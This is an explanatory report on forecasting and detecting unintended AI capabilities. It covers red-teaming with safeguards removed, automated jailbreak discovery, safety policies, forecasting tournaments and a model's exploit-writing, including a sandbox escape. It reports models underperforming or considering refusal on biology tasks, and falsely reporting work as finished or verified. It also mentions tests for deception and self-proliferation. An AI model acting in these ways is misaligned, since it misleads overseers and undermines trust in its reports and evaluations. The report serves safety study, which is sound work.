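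Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in OpenAI's safety tests and in real use. Telling the models that they were being evaluated made no significant difference, but describing the test's purpose shifted their success rates substantially, with correct and incorrect descriptions having opposite effects.

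All six models did worse in the tests than in comparable real situations, so these tests made them look less safe than they were. Hsu and Arnesen studied how agents choose to act, not the most they can do, but a similar misunderstanding could plausibly lower a capability score. Testers could check this by stating the test's purpose in some runs and leaving it out in others.

### Passing a test without doing the job

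Tests can also overstate how useful a model is. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) examined code changes that AI agents had written for SWE-bench Verified, which uses automated tests to check whether a change fixes a real software problem. Four people who maintain the software reviewed 296 AI-written changes without knowing who or what had written them. The changes covered 95 problems and came from five models, the newest from late 2025.

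Reviewers disagree about code, so METR also gave them 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. The reviewers accepted only 68% of these, and METR divided each model's acceptance rate by that figure. A model with 34% of its changes accepted would therefore have an adjusted rate of 50%. Even after this adjustment, about half of the changes that passed the automated tests would not have been accepted. On average, the models' adjusted acceptance rates were 24 percentage points below their benchmark scores. If a forecaster correctly predicted a benchmark score of 60%, only about 36% of the model's solutions might be usable.

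Weak evidence suggests that acceptance was improving about 10 points a year more slowly than the benchmark scores. The difference was no longer statistically significant when METR counted only the models that were the best available when released.

The reviewers' reasons matter for judging risk. Some rejected changes broke other code or didn't fix the problem, which would matter to any user. Others were merely badly written or ignored the project's conventions, which would matter little to someone who needed malicious code to work once. The agents also had only one attempt and couldn't revise their work in response to comments, as human programmers normally can. METR thinks that better prompting and elicitation could fix many of the remaining problems, so the reviewers' verdicts may understate what the agents could do, even if the benchmark scores overstate how useful they were.

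## Red-teaming and testing before release

Elicitation helps testers measure an ability they have already chosen to test. Before a release, a developer also has to decide which abilities to test, who should test them, and how far below a danger level the results must fall. This work includes red-teaming, in which people or other models search for harmful or surprising outputs.

### How a campaign runs

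A detailed public account of one campaign is Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5, from June. (A system card is a developer's report on a model's tested capabilities and risks.) Anthropic released the model in two forms. Fable 5, for general use, has filters that block advanced biology and hacking requests, and Mythos 5, for vetted partners, has fewer restrictions. Several groups tested it first, and they did not all test the same version:

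| Testers | Task | Version |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's and outside experts | Seek help with every stage of making a biological or chemical weapon | Earlier, safeguards removed |
| Five teams of three | Plan a catastrophic biological scenario | Earlier, safeguards removed |
| Ten PhD chemists, three of them with only the internet | Plan a new chemical agent | Earlier, safeguards removed |
| Six biologists, each paired with an AI expert | Protect a crop from an imaginary engineered disease, in 16 hours | Final |
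| METR | 38 difficult software tasks | Pre-release snapshot |
| Anthropic's staff | Their ordinary work | Nearly final |

Testers remove a model's safeguards because a refusal hides what the model can do. The version they used was an earlier one, which Anthropic did not directly compare with the final model but expected to have similar dangerous abilities. Even without safeguards, the model considered refusing or underperforming on a small fraction of the biology tasks.

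The groups were also small. In the crop exercise, three teams included specialists in plant disease and three had general microbiologists. Two of the general teams beat all three specialist teams, and Anthropic called this the strongest sign that the model might replace scarce experts. If all six teams had been equally good, general teams would have taken the top two places 20% of the time. All the teams also had the model, so nobody knows how they would have ranked without it.

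Outside testers usually see less than the developer's staff. METR could send prompts to Mythos 5 and read its answers, and Anthropic gave METR a little more information. The model solved some tasks that no public model METR had tested could solve, and METR could not put an upper limit on its abilities. METR said that a more confident assessment would require more time, tests and information.

METR (2026) dates the observations in its summary for Claude Mythos 5.2 to September 23, almost seven weeks before the model's release on November 9. That gave Anthropic time to respond, but METR had tested an early snapshot and could not have seen anything that later training added. METR worked under an unpaid agreement, and Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text.

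### Checklists and open-ended exploration

Much of a testing campaign consists of fixed sets of tests for known dangers. For example, Anthropic uses a set of virology questions with images, on which experts average 22% and Mythos 5 scored 56%. Developers give every model the same test, so they can plot a trend and set a threshold.

A checklist of tasks can't rule out a capability once models pass it. Anthropic previously used a set of AI research tasks as a "rule-out" test. A model that failed them almost certainly couldn't speed up research much, but one that passed might still lack other skills that research requires. Mythos 5 passed all but one, so the company now reports the scores only for comparison.

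Only open-ended exploration can find an ability that nobody listed. Testers try whatever occurs to them and follow up on anything odd. A developer's own staff do a lot of this without meaning to, because they bring the model problems that no test designer thought of. Anthropic examined a sample of 886 such uses of Mythos 5, looking for mistakes that a competent employee wouldn't make. In 41, the model stated an unchecked guess as fact, and in 16 it reported work as finished or verified when it wasn't.

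Anthropic used these mistakes as evidence that the model couldn't replace its researchers. A developer could look for unintended abilities more effectively by searching the same records for tasks that the model completed although the staff had expected it to fail.

Finding nothing through exploration is only weak evidence that a model has no unlisted abilities. As with rare harmful outputs, the chance of finding one depends on the number of tries. If an unlisted ability would show up in one of every 2,000 tasks that testers might think of, they would need about 6,000 tries for a 95% chance of finding it, and few teams of people can try that many.

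### Automated Capability Discovery

*Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration* (Lu, Hu and Clune, 2025) uses one language model, the "scientist", to explore what another, the "subject", can do by inventing tasks for it. The scientist and subject can be the same model.

The search starts from a small archive of trivial tasks, such as repeating a greeting. In each round, the scientist model looks at a random sample from the archive and writes a new family of tasks as a computer program that contains instructions, examples and a scoring rule. It checks how easily the subject model solves the tasks and adjusts their difficulty. It then compares the new family with the most similar ones in the archive and keeps only families that are "interestingly new". The subject attempts the remaining tasks several times, reasoning step by step. A program scores the tasks that have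 a single right answer, and OpenAI's GPT-4o judges the rest. The family goes into the archive as a discovered capability if the subject consistently succeeds, or as a failure if the subject consistently fails.

In the main experiment, GPT-4o both created the tasks and attempted them. Over 5,000 rounds, it produced 1,330 new tasks at about ten cents each, in 25 broad groups that included puzzles, programming and legal interpretation. Some of its successes and failures were surprising. It solved a 17-clue logic riddle that the researchers couldn't find online, but failed to carry out three arithmetic operations in a row.

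About 27% of all proposals in the search were new enough to keep, and the rate was still around 20% at the end. The search had therefore not exhausted the tasks GPT-4o could propose, and it was even further from covering all the tasks GPT-4o could do.

Lu and colleagues then asked people to review the tasks and the answers. The reviewers considered 92.2% of the tasks clear and valid. To compare the automatic scoring with the reviewers' verdicts, the researchers used the F1 score, which combines two rates:

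F1 = 2PR/(P + R)

P is the share of answers the automatic scoring marked correct that people also considered correct, and R is the share of answers people considered correct that the automatic scoring also marked correct. The result was 0.86, which would follow from a P of 82% and an R of 90%, for example. The automatic scoring marked slightly too many answers correct, and it agreed less with people on tasks that people rated "very difficult".

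That last result limits how much the method can reveal about dangerous abilities, which are likely to involve very difficult tasks. The reviewers may also have made mistakes on those tasks. GPT-4o also invented the tasks, attempted them and judged many of the answers. The tests therefore couldn't include tasks that GPT-4o couldn't come up with, and it might not have recognized a good answer that was too advanced for it to evaluate. Using tasks whose answers a program can check avoids the second problem but not the first.

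The method detects abilities in a finished model rather than forecasting them, but its results could help with later forecasts. Lu and colleagues gave the same 1,330 tasks, unchanged, to a weaker model, Llama 3 8B. A developer could likewise give a newly discovered task to its older and smaller models to get the scores a forecaster needs.

Anthropic has since automated a narrower kind of search. In February 2026 it set a goal of building a system that finds jailbreaks (ways around a model's safeguards) at least as well as the hundreds of people in its bug bounty program, which pays outsiders for finding them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company compared the system with bounties on its biological weapons filters that ran from April to September, and declared the goal met in October. This is encouraging for automated red-teaming, but the search began with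 a known danger. A system like this wouldn't find an unlisted ability unless someone also told it to look for one.

### What Anthropic's safety policy requires

Developers publish safety frameworks that link test results to safeguards. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July has thresholds for four dangers: known chemical and biological weapons, novel ones, sabotage by AI systems in sensitive roles, and automated research.

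Under this policy, Anthropic publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. It publishes a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, or within 30 days of concluding that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research than any it has already analyzed. The 30-day rule matters because staff may use a powerful model long before the public does. In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that, as an experiment, the company would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on AI capabilities.

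A model meets the automated research threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The threshold is also met if the company observes or expects AI progress at twice the normal rate (two years' worth in one year), plausibly because of automation.

The policy does not set a lower, early-warning level for automated research, though Anthropic writes that it "may be sensible" to add thresholds that are earlier or easier to measure. Anthropic also says it can't yet specify in much detail which tests will determine whether a model has crossed a threshold.

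Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from 2025, allowed the company to release a model with its ordinary safeguards if the model's abilities were "sufficiently far away" from the capability thresholds. The policy did not give outsiders a number for checking this safety margin.

### The European Union's code of practice

The EU's AI Act places special obligations on companies that offer the most advanced general-purpose models. A voluntary code of practice gives them one way to comply. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is the part of that code that covers severe, large-scale risks, which the Act calls systemic.

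Companies that sign the code commit to open-ended testing "with a view to identifying unexpected behaviours, capability boundaries, or emergent properties". But they do this testing to analyze a systemic risk they have already identified. The code lists four such risks (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation), and companies must consider whether there are others. The code doesn't specify how much open-ended testing is enough.

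The code also requires forecasts. For each systemic risk, a company defines measurable tiers of capability, including at least one that its model hasn't reached. It then estimates when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and the company has to explain its assumptions and uncertainties. Such an estimate meets several of the conditions for a scoreable forecast, although the company chooses the tiers itself and doesn't have to publish the full document. Digital Watch's *EU advances GPAI framework with focus on forecasting systemic risks* reports that the Commission has since discussed these estimates with the code's signatories.

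The code requires a company to include a safety margin when it decides whether a risk is acceptable. The company chooses the size of the margin, but must take into account possible improvements after the test, the chance that testers failed to draw out the model's full ability, and the accuracy of similar assessments in the past. This last factor gives companies a reason to track the accuracy of their forecasts.

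Under the Commission's code, companies run lighter tests at chosen points during development and a full assessment before release. They update their reports on their most capable models at least every six months, unless nothing relevant has changed or a more capable model is less than a month away. They also describe how their models may differ over the following six months. Testing teams should get the version with the fewest safeguards, and the code gives 20 business days as an appropriate minimum for most tests.

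Companies must also bring in independent testers, unless they search early and find nobody qualified, or the model is "similarly safe or safer" than one they have already assessed. For the second exemption, the model must score no higher than the earlier one on light benchmarks, apart from minor differences, and the company must know of no change that would materially increase the risk. A model with a dangerous ability that nobody had listed could meet both conditions, so outside testers would have no chance to find that ability.

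### How large a safety margin must be

For an ability with a steady trend, a developer can calculate how large a margin it needs. If an ability doubles every d months and t months pass between tests, it grows by a factor of

2^(t/d)

The table uses METR's latest doubling time for time horizons, 3.6 months, and its earlier estimate of seven.

| Time between tests | Growth if the doubling time is 3.6 months | Growth if it is 7 months |
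|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.2 times | 1.1 times |
| 3 months | 1.8 times | 1.3 times |
| 6 months | 3.2 times | 1.8 times |
| 12 months | 10 times | 3.3 times |

Suppose a developer tests its models every six months and decides that a model with a time horizon of 100 hours would need much stronger safeguards. At the faster pace, it would have to prepare those safeguards once a test showed a horizon of about 31 hours, because a model might pass 100 hours before the next test. If tests also understate the horizon by a factor of 1.5, the developer would have to start when a test showed about 21 hours.

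A margin based on an outdated trend can be far too small. A developer that still assumed a seven-month doubling time would wait until a test showed a horizon of 55 hours. If its latest model reached 54 hours and the true doubling time was 3.6 months, its models would reach about 171 hours by the next test.

Testing more often reduces the margin required, which favors the three-month end of Anthropic's reporting range. But the calculation works only for abilities that have a unit, a measured trend and smooth growth. The margin doesn't protect against a larger jump, and nobody has a comparable unit for the ability to design a biological weapon.

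### Using the trend as evidence

Developers also use trends to judge a model they have just tested. In June 2026, Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 did not cross the threshold for automated research, mainly because the model did not seem close to replacing the company's researchers. Anthropic also argued that the model's abilities were on the expected trend, so progress wasn't speeding up in the way the threshold describes.

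Mythos 5 scored 161.3 on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, compared with 158.9 for Claude Mythos Preview, the company's previous best model, from April. Both models were above the trend line fitted to earlier models, by about the same amount. Anthropic therefore concluded that Mythos Preview had shifted the line upward once and that progress had then continued at the old rate.

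This is reasonable evidence against an accelerating series of jumps, but two months is a short time to measure a rate. Epoch AI's public index has recently risen by about 14 points a year. At that pace, Anthropic's best score would have risen from 158.9 to 161.2 in two months, and at twice that pace it would have reached 163.6. The 95% interval for Mythos 5, from 157.3 to 165.4, includes both scores. The comparison between the two models may be more precise than this interval suggests, because they took many of the same tests.

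Moving the trend line after a jump also makes later models look normal. If a developer's models jumped ahead once a year and improved at the old rate in between, most releases would appear on trend, even though progress over several years would be much faster than before. METR later compared whole years and found that Anthropic's pace on this index had about doubled.

In June, Anthropic also had internal measures of research speed, mostly unpublished, which did not show a sustained doubling due to AI. METR considered its own results consistent with a "roughly on-trend" improvement, although it could not set an upper limit. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 again described the model's effect on research as "in line with current trends".

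By November, Anthropic had changed its conclusion about whether it had met the automated research threshold, but not its conclusion about its released models. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a financial filing of November 10 in which Anthropic says it has met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. One day earlier, Anthropic wrote in the system card for Mythos 5.2 that the model had not met it, "though this assessment is uncertain". The statements are compatible because the system card reports an attempt to detect the capability in that model, while the filing contains a forecast. The forecast triggered the threshold before tests of any released model did.

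### Biology tests and sudden steps

Anthropic has no such trend for biological weapons. It treats its recent models as able to help someone with basic training make a known weapon, mainly because it can't rule this out. A model reaches the higher threshold, for new weapons, if it can replace the few world-leading specialists a well-funded team would otherwise need. In June, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 was close to this threshold but had not reached it.

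Anthropic's automated tests could not have settled whether the model crossed the threshold, because it already did better than the average expert on the virology questions and matched top performers in the US labor market at modeling and designing genetic sequences. Anthropic judged that the model remained below the threshold because it rarely had original ideas and tended to carry out flawed plans even after noticing the flaws. These conclusions came largely from expert panels and trials. Anthropic also could not check before release whether the model's biological designs would work.

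The company left itself some margin. Although it judged Mythos 5 to be below the higher threshold, it added filters to Fable 5 that block advanced biology research. It kept the same filters for Fable 5.1 in September, when it again judged the model to be below the threshold "with some uncertainty".

Anthropic reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.2 in November. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) agreed but doubted that such tests would catch a sudden jump in ability in advance.

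The doubt is justified because nobody has a score for originality or strategic judgment that they could track across models, so Anthropic can't estimate how far its models are from overcoming either weakness. If the next model overcame both at once, Anthropic would have no warning from the current model's results. Testers might still detect the change before release by repeating the expert trials on a nearly final version, but the developer would then have weeks to respond instead of months. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) acknowledges a similar problem in its assessment of sabotage by AI systems, listing among the limitations that relevant capabilities "might change suddenly with scale".

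## Forecasting surveys and tournaments

A developer can ask well-informed people when they expect models to show scientific originality, even though nobody has a score for it that a forecaster could extrapolate. Since 2021, several groups have collected dated forecasts about AI from specialists and from people with a good forecasting record, and later compared them with the results.

### The MATH and MMLU forecasts

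In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a professor at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts for four benchmarks from Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate predictions. Between 60 and 70 people predicted the best score any model would reach by June 30 of each of the next four years. One benchmark was MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems on which the best model then scored 6.9%.

| Test | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
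|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Recognizing actions in videos | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Recognizing images altered to fool the model | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The MATH and MMLU results both fell outside the forecasters' 90% ranges. The forecasters had expected 52% on MATH by June 2025, which Steinhardt thought surprisingly high at the time. Models nearly reached that score three years early. The Metaculus question by Barnett (2021), *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset*, resolved at 94.8% on January 1, 2025.

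Nearly all of the 2022 forecasting error on MATH came from one model, Google's Minerva, which raised the best score from 7% to 50% on the day the forecasts came due. If Google had announced it a day later, the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high. Google had trained Minerva on an extra 26 billion tokens of mathematical text, so its mathematical ability was not an unintended capability. To predict its score, forecasters had to guess what a developer would choose to train for.

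Low pay and an awkward interface may explain part of the error, but probably not most of it. Steinhardt also paid Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a strong record, about $2,500 to forecast scores on the MATH benchmark. The group could draw its probability curve freely, yet Minerva's 2022 score was already at about the 75th percentile of its forecast for 2026.

Forecasts made after Minerva were more accurate. In *AI forecasting two years in* (2023), Steinhardt scored predictions for June 2023. The MATH result, 69.6%, fell at the 41st percentile of Steinhardt's forecast, and the MMLU result at the 66th. The crowd on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, did slightly better. The Hypermind group again missed MMLU badly, even though its forecasts closed a month later than Steinhardt's and Metaculus's.

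GPT-4 set the MMLU record that decided the 2023 question. One participant commented on Steinhardt's post that they had declined to forecast MMLU because they had known GPT-4's score many months before the public did, so insiders had already detected an ability that the public was still forecasting.

### The 2022 tournament

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger exercise with 169 domain experts and superforecasters, who are generalists with an excellent record in earlier forecasting contests. The participants made predictions about AI, climate, pandemics and nuclear weapons, and then tried to persuade one another.

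By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known outcomes. The institute's scoring, in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk*, includes the probabilities that each group had given to what happened in AI:

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
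| Gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups underestimated progress on all four. These errors are closer to one surprise than to four, because general improvements in language models affected progress on all of them. Progress continued after AI systems reached gold-medal level, and *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) notes that several had perfect scores at the next year's Olympiad.

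Steinhardt suggests that the experts' advantage over the superforecasters may have come simply from knowing about Minerva in time. In the first round, the superforecasters' 95th percentile for MATH in 2024 was only 55%, barely above what Minerva had just scored. Steinhardt attributes this to their failure to anticipate Minerva.

The participants overestimated progress in green hydrogen and in capturing carbon dioxide from the air, so they were not pessimistic about technology in general. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individuals in neither group beat a simple rule that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate, but it still didn't clearly beat the trend rule. Many of the questions concerned rare events or slow-moving quantities, which suit such rules. Trend rules are much less suited to a case like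 Minerva, because MATH scores had barely moved in the year before it.

### When models would match a team of virologists

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* is more relevant to unintended capabilities, because it concerned a hazardous ability that was not a stated training target. The institute surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. In one question, it asked when an AI system would outperform the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT). The median answer was after 2030. By April 2025, a few months after the survey, OpenAI's o3 had matched the top team.

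The nonprofit SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety built the VCT to measure practical knowledge that textbooks seldom contain. According to *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, 68 virologists wrote more than 500 questions from their own laboratory experience. Each question describes an experiment, often with an image, and asks what went wrong or what to do next. Other experts reviewed the questions without knowing who had written them, and the team removed any that non-experts could answer by searching the web, which left 322. Virologists averaged 22.1% on questions matched to their specialties. The model o3 scored 43.8% on the whole test and beat 94% of the virologists on their matched questions.

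SecureBio's explanation is that the models' training text contains much expert consensus, scattered across papers, forums and patents. If that is right, the ability was a by-product of training on broad data.

Another reason for the surprise is that the forecasters lacked evidence that testers could have collected earlier. When SecureBio ran older models on the finished test, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, from February 2024, beat the median virologist, and a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet from October 2024 scored at the 75th percentile. With o3 at the 94th, the scores rose fairly steadily, and a forecaster could have extrapolated the trend if the test had existed a year sooner. *AIs are expert level at many virology skills*, which announced the test, acknowledges that public models had overtaken experts "many months before our evaluation could confirm it".

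A high VCT score does not mean that a model can help someone make a weapon. The test leaves out the most hazardous material, and its answers are those that a few virologists agreed on. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which uses the test on a newer model, describes the test as a measure of virology knowledge, not of the ability to carry out an attack.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the median expert put the risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if AI matched the top team. The experts expected most of the added risk from AI to disappear if models had safeguards and screening of synthetic DNA orders was mandatory. They recommended these precautions even though they believed AI was at least five years from matching the top team.

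### Overestimating help in the laboratory

Forecasters made the opposite mistake when the question was about what people could do with a model's help. The nonprofit Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete three laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. It chose at random who could use only the internet and who could also use language models from mid-2025, some with their biological safeguards removed. Before the results were in, the Forecasting Research Institute asked three groups to predict what share of each group would complete all three tasks. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, report the median forecasts:

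| Forecasters | Internet only | Internet and language models |
|---|---|---|
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| 17 virology experts | 30% | 40% |
| All 77, including 30 biosecurity experts | 12% | 27% |
| **Actual result** | **6.6%** | **5.2%** |

The percentages correspond to about five successful novices in one group and four in the other, so the trial can't rule out a modest benefit. But the forecasters clearly overestimated how much language models would help, since a success rate of 27% would have meant about 20 successes in the group that had them.

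The forecasters in the earlier study had expected models to take years to reach a test score that o3 reached within months. But they also expected models of o3's generation to improve novices' success in the laboratory far more than those models did. A survey limited to a benchmark can therefore make people seem to underestimate AI, even if they might overestimate its practical effects.

Before the trial's results came out, the later group's median estimate of the risk of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 was 0.3%. This was the same as the first group's baseline, even though models had by then met the condition under which the first group expected the risk to be 1.5%. The evidence is weak because the respondents and the exact definition of an outbreak were different, but it suggests that people don't always revise a forecast as they said they would.

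### Recent surveys

In the 2025 AI Digest survey, 421 people predicted where AI would stand at the end of that year. Most of them expected rapid progress, and most of those with experience in AI had worked in the field for five years or less. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median forecasts with the results:

| Test | Best score at first | Median forecast | Result |
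|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research problems, where 1 is the level of human experts) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking puzzles) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (ordinary computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

These forecasts are much better than those of 2021, though some had a smaller increase to predict than the table suggests. The first results for o3, which the organizers added to the survey several weeks after it opened, had raised the best scores to 71.7% on SWE-bench and 24% on FrontierMath. The largest error was on Cybench, the test most directly related to misuse. Epoch AI read some respondents' explanations and found that many had not extrapolated the existing trend, and that many expected companies to avoid publishing high hacking scores.

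Survey respondents also estimated the probability that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk from medium to high. Their median estimate was 30%, and OpenAI did raise the rating. Epoch AI concludes that respondents underestimated how much models could help non-experts. Active Site's trial gives some reason to doubt this, at least for models from the middle of the year. The respondents may instead have misjudged how cautious OpenAI's ratings would be.

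The Forecasting Research Institute surveys the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) every month. In August and September 2025, LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) asked 277 experts how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium Prize problem, one of several famous open questions in mathematics. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that the median expert gave it a 60% chance by 2040. OpenAI published a solution to one of these problems, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026. An early success is consistent with the forecast, although if the chance were the same every year, 60% over 15 years would imply only about 6% for the first.

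In April and May 2026, LEAP asked about METR's time horizons, this time for tasks that a model completes 80% of the time. The longest was then 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports median forecasts for the end of the year of 3.4 hours from experts and 3.5 from superforecasters. Before the survey closed, METR measured Claude Mythos Preview at 3 hours and 6 minutes, so more than four-fifths of the increase that the experts expected by December had already happened.

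METR's November figure of up to 27 hours at 50% success corresponds to just under 7 hours at 80% on the simple curve used earlier. That is roughly twice the forecast, though METR had moved to harder tasks by then. The median expert forecast for reaching a horizon of 8 hours at 80% was 2030, and the median superforecaster forecast was 2028.

### Experts and generalists

Neither experts nor superforecasters have been consistently more accurate. In the 2022 tournament, AI experts gave higher probabilities than superforecasters to the benchmark results that occurred, but in the laboratory study the superforecasters were the most accurate group and the virologists the least. Parry and colleagues caution that the samples were small, though the order of the three groups stayed the same in more than 75% of their resamples. Both experts and superforecasters missed the virology threshold by years.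 Their forecasts of METR's time horizons for the end of 2026 were almost identical, but the superforecasters expected the 8-hour mark two years sooner.

One plausible explanation is that knowing AI research well helps people predict test scores, while knowing virology doesn't help them predict what a beginner with a chatbot will manage to do. But people who volunteer for a tournament are not typical of their field. Steinhardt also found that researchers' formal forecasts in 2022 were better than the casual opinions they had offered a year earlier, and suspects this is partly because they put more effort into the forecasts.

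### What the questions leave out

These forecasts of test scores have more often been too low than too high, but the record doesn't justify a standard correction. The exercises cover a few dozen AI questions at most, and many of those are about tests whose scores rise together. Adding 20 points to every forecast would have improved the one for Cybench but worsened the one for SWE-bench.

Most of the questions also concern public benchmarks, which developers can train for. A developer could instead commission forecasts of its own tests for dangerous abilities, as Google DeepMind did in 2024 for *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*. Phuong and colleagues tested Gemini 1.0 models for persuasion and deception, hacking, self-proliferation (spreading and sustaining themselves without human help) and reasoning about themselves. They found early warning signs but no strong dangerous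 capabilities, and they had professional forecasters predict future results. Outsiders can score such forecasts only if the developer keeps running the same tests on new models and publishes the results.

Surveys also depend on someone having thought of the ability. The virology study asked about 13 possible capabilities, all chosen because its organizers already considered them dangerous. The question about OpenAI's risk rating came closer to covering unlisted abilities, because it specified a kind of harm but not the skill that would lead to it. Organizers could also ask how many hazardous abilities developers will report in the next year that no current test covers. That forecast could be scored, and it would indicate how much open-ended testing to plan, though not which abilities to look for.

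## Developers' reports of surprising abilities found before release

Developers sometimes report finding a hazardous ability in an unreleased model and say they never trained the model to have it. The best-documented case dates from April 2026, when Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview was very good at writing exploits, programs that use a flaw in other software to take control of it. Anthropic withheld the model from general release but gave access to organizations that maintain important software, so that they could fix flaws before other models reached the same level.

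### Exploit writing in Claude Mythos Preview

A model can be much better at finding software flaws than at exploiting them. In early 2026, Anthropic used its leading model, Claude Opus 4.6, to search the code of Mozilla's Firefox browser for two weeks. Anthropic reports that the model found 22 flaws, 14 of which Mozilla rated as high-severity. The researchers then asked the model to write exploits for them. It succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, which cost about $4,000 in total.

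Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, report that when they repeated the experiment, Mythos Preview wrote a working exploit 181 times and gained partial control in another 29 attempts. They also ran each model once on about 7,000 entry points in roughly a thousand open-source projects, and graded the worst crash it caused from tier 1, a basic crash, to tier 5, complete control of the program.

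| Worst crash | Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, each | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1 and 2 | 150 to 175 at tier 1, about 100 at tier 2 | 595 in total |
| Tiers 3 and 4 | 1 | A handful |
| Tier 5 | 0 | 10 |

The number of minor crashes more than doubled, while complete takeovers (tier 5) went from none to ten. If a takeover requires several steps to succeed in a row, we would expect a steep rise at the top of the scale, as with all-or-nothing scoring of long answers. The improvement at tier 5 could be as small as threefold or very much larger, because a model that truly succeeded in 3 of every 7,000 runs would still score zero about 5% of the time.

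Carlini and colleagues write that Anthropic "did not explicitly train" the model to have these abilities, which they attribute to general improvements in programming, reasoning and autonomy.

### What the Firefox result measured

According to the system card, Anthropic gave each model five attempts at each of 50 groups of Firefox crashes, or 250 attempts in all. Almost every successful attempt by Mythos Preview relied on the same two flaws, so the 181 successes were not 181 different exploits.

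Anthropic then removed those two flaws and ran the test again. *Section 3*, an online transcription of the system card's cybersecurity results, reports that the share of Mythos Preview's attempts that ended in a complete exploit fell from 72.4% to 4.4%. The model still gained at least partial control in 85.2% of attempts, compared with 7.6% for Opus 4.6. So Mythos Preview outperformed the older model even without the two flaws, though its ability to complete exploits in this test largely depended on them.

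The test environment also lacked some of the browser's defenses, including the sandbox, a barrier that separates a web page from the rest of the computer. Mozilla told Axios that an attacker would have needed to combine the reported flaws with others (Axios' *Mozilla fixes 22 security flaws flagged by Anthropic's AI* (2026)). The Firefox score is therefore limited evidence, but Mythos Preview could sometimes get past such defenses. Carlini and colleagues describe another browser exploit in which it combined four flaws and escaped the sandbox.

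When Anthropic released Mythos Preview to partners, no public test was hard enough to measure its ability to write exploits. Two academic tests appeared within weeks, and *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. ExploitBench uses 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. Mythos Preview achieved full control with 21 of them, and no other model did so with any of them using the same agent software. ExploitGym uses 898 flaws in a wider range of programs, with the main defenses switched off and a two-hour limit. Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 and Opus 4.6 on 15.

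Between the same two models, the success rate therefore rose about tenfold on ExploitGym and roughly a hundredfold on Firefox. A third test measures how much money a model can steal from 12 cryptocurrency programs in a simulation. Mythos Preview took $35 million and the next-best model took $20 million. Mythos Preview did better on all three tests, but a forecaster would estimate a different size of jump from each.

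### A vague forecast and a timely detection

Anthropic had publicly warned of a change like this. Its March post on the Firefox work described Opus 4.6 as far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them, and added that the gap was unlikely to last "very long". The warning was right about the direction, but it gave no date, score or probability, so it would have looked just as correct if the change had come a year later.

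The security researchers' warning may not have been a forecast. Anthropic made an early version of Mythos Preview available to its staff on February 24, ten days before Axios covered the Firefox work on March 6. If the researchers had already tried the new model on exploits, they were warning about something they had found. Carlini and colleagues say only that their findings came from the month before April 7, so the public record doesn't show whether the warning came after such tests.

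Early signs during training also suggested that the model would be so capable that Anthropic, for the first time, held a 24-hour review before letting staff use it widely. The review was meant to check whether the model might damage the company's own systems, not to predict exploits.

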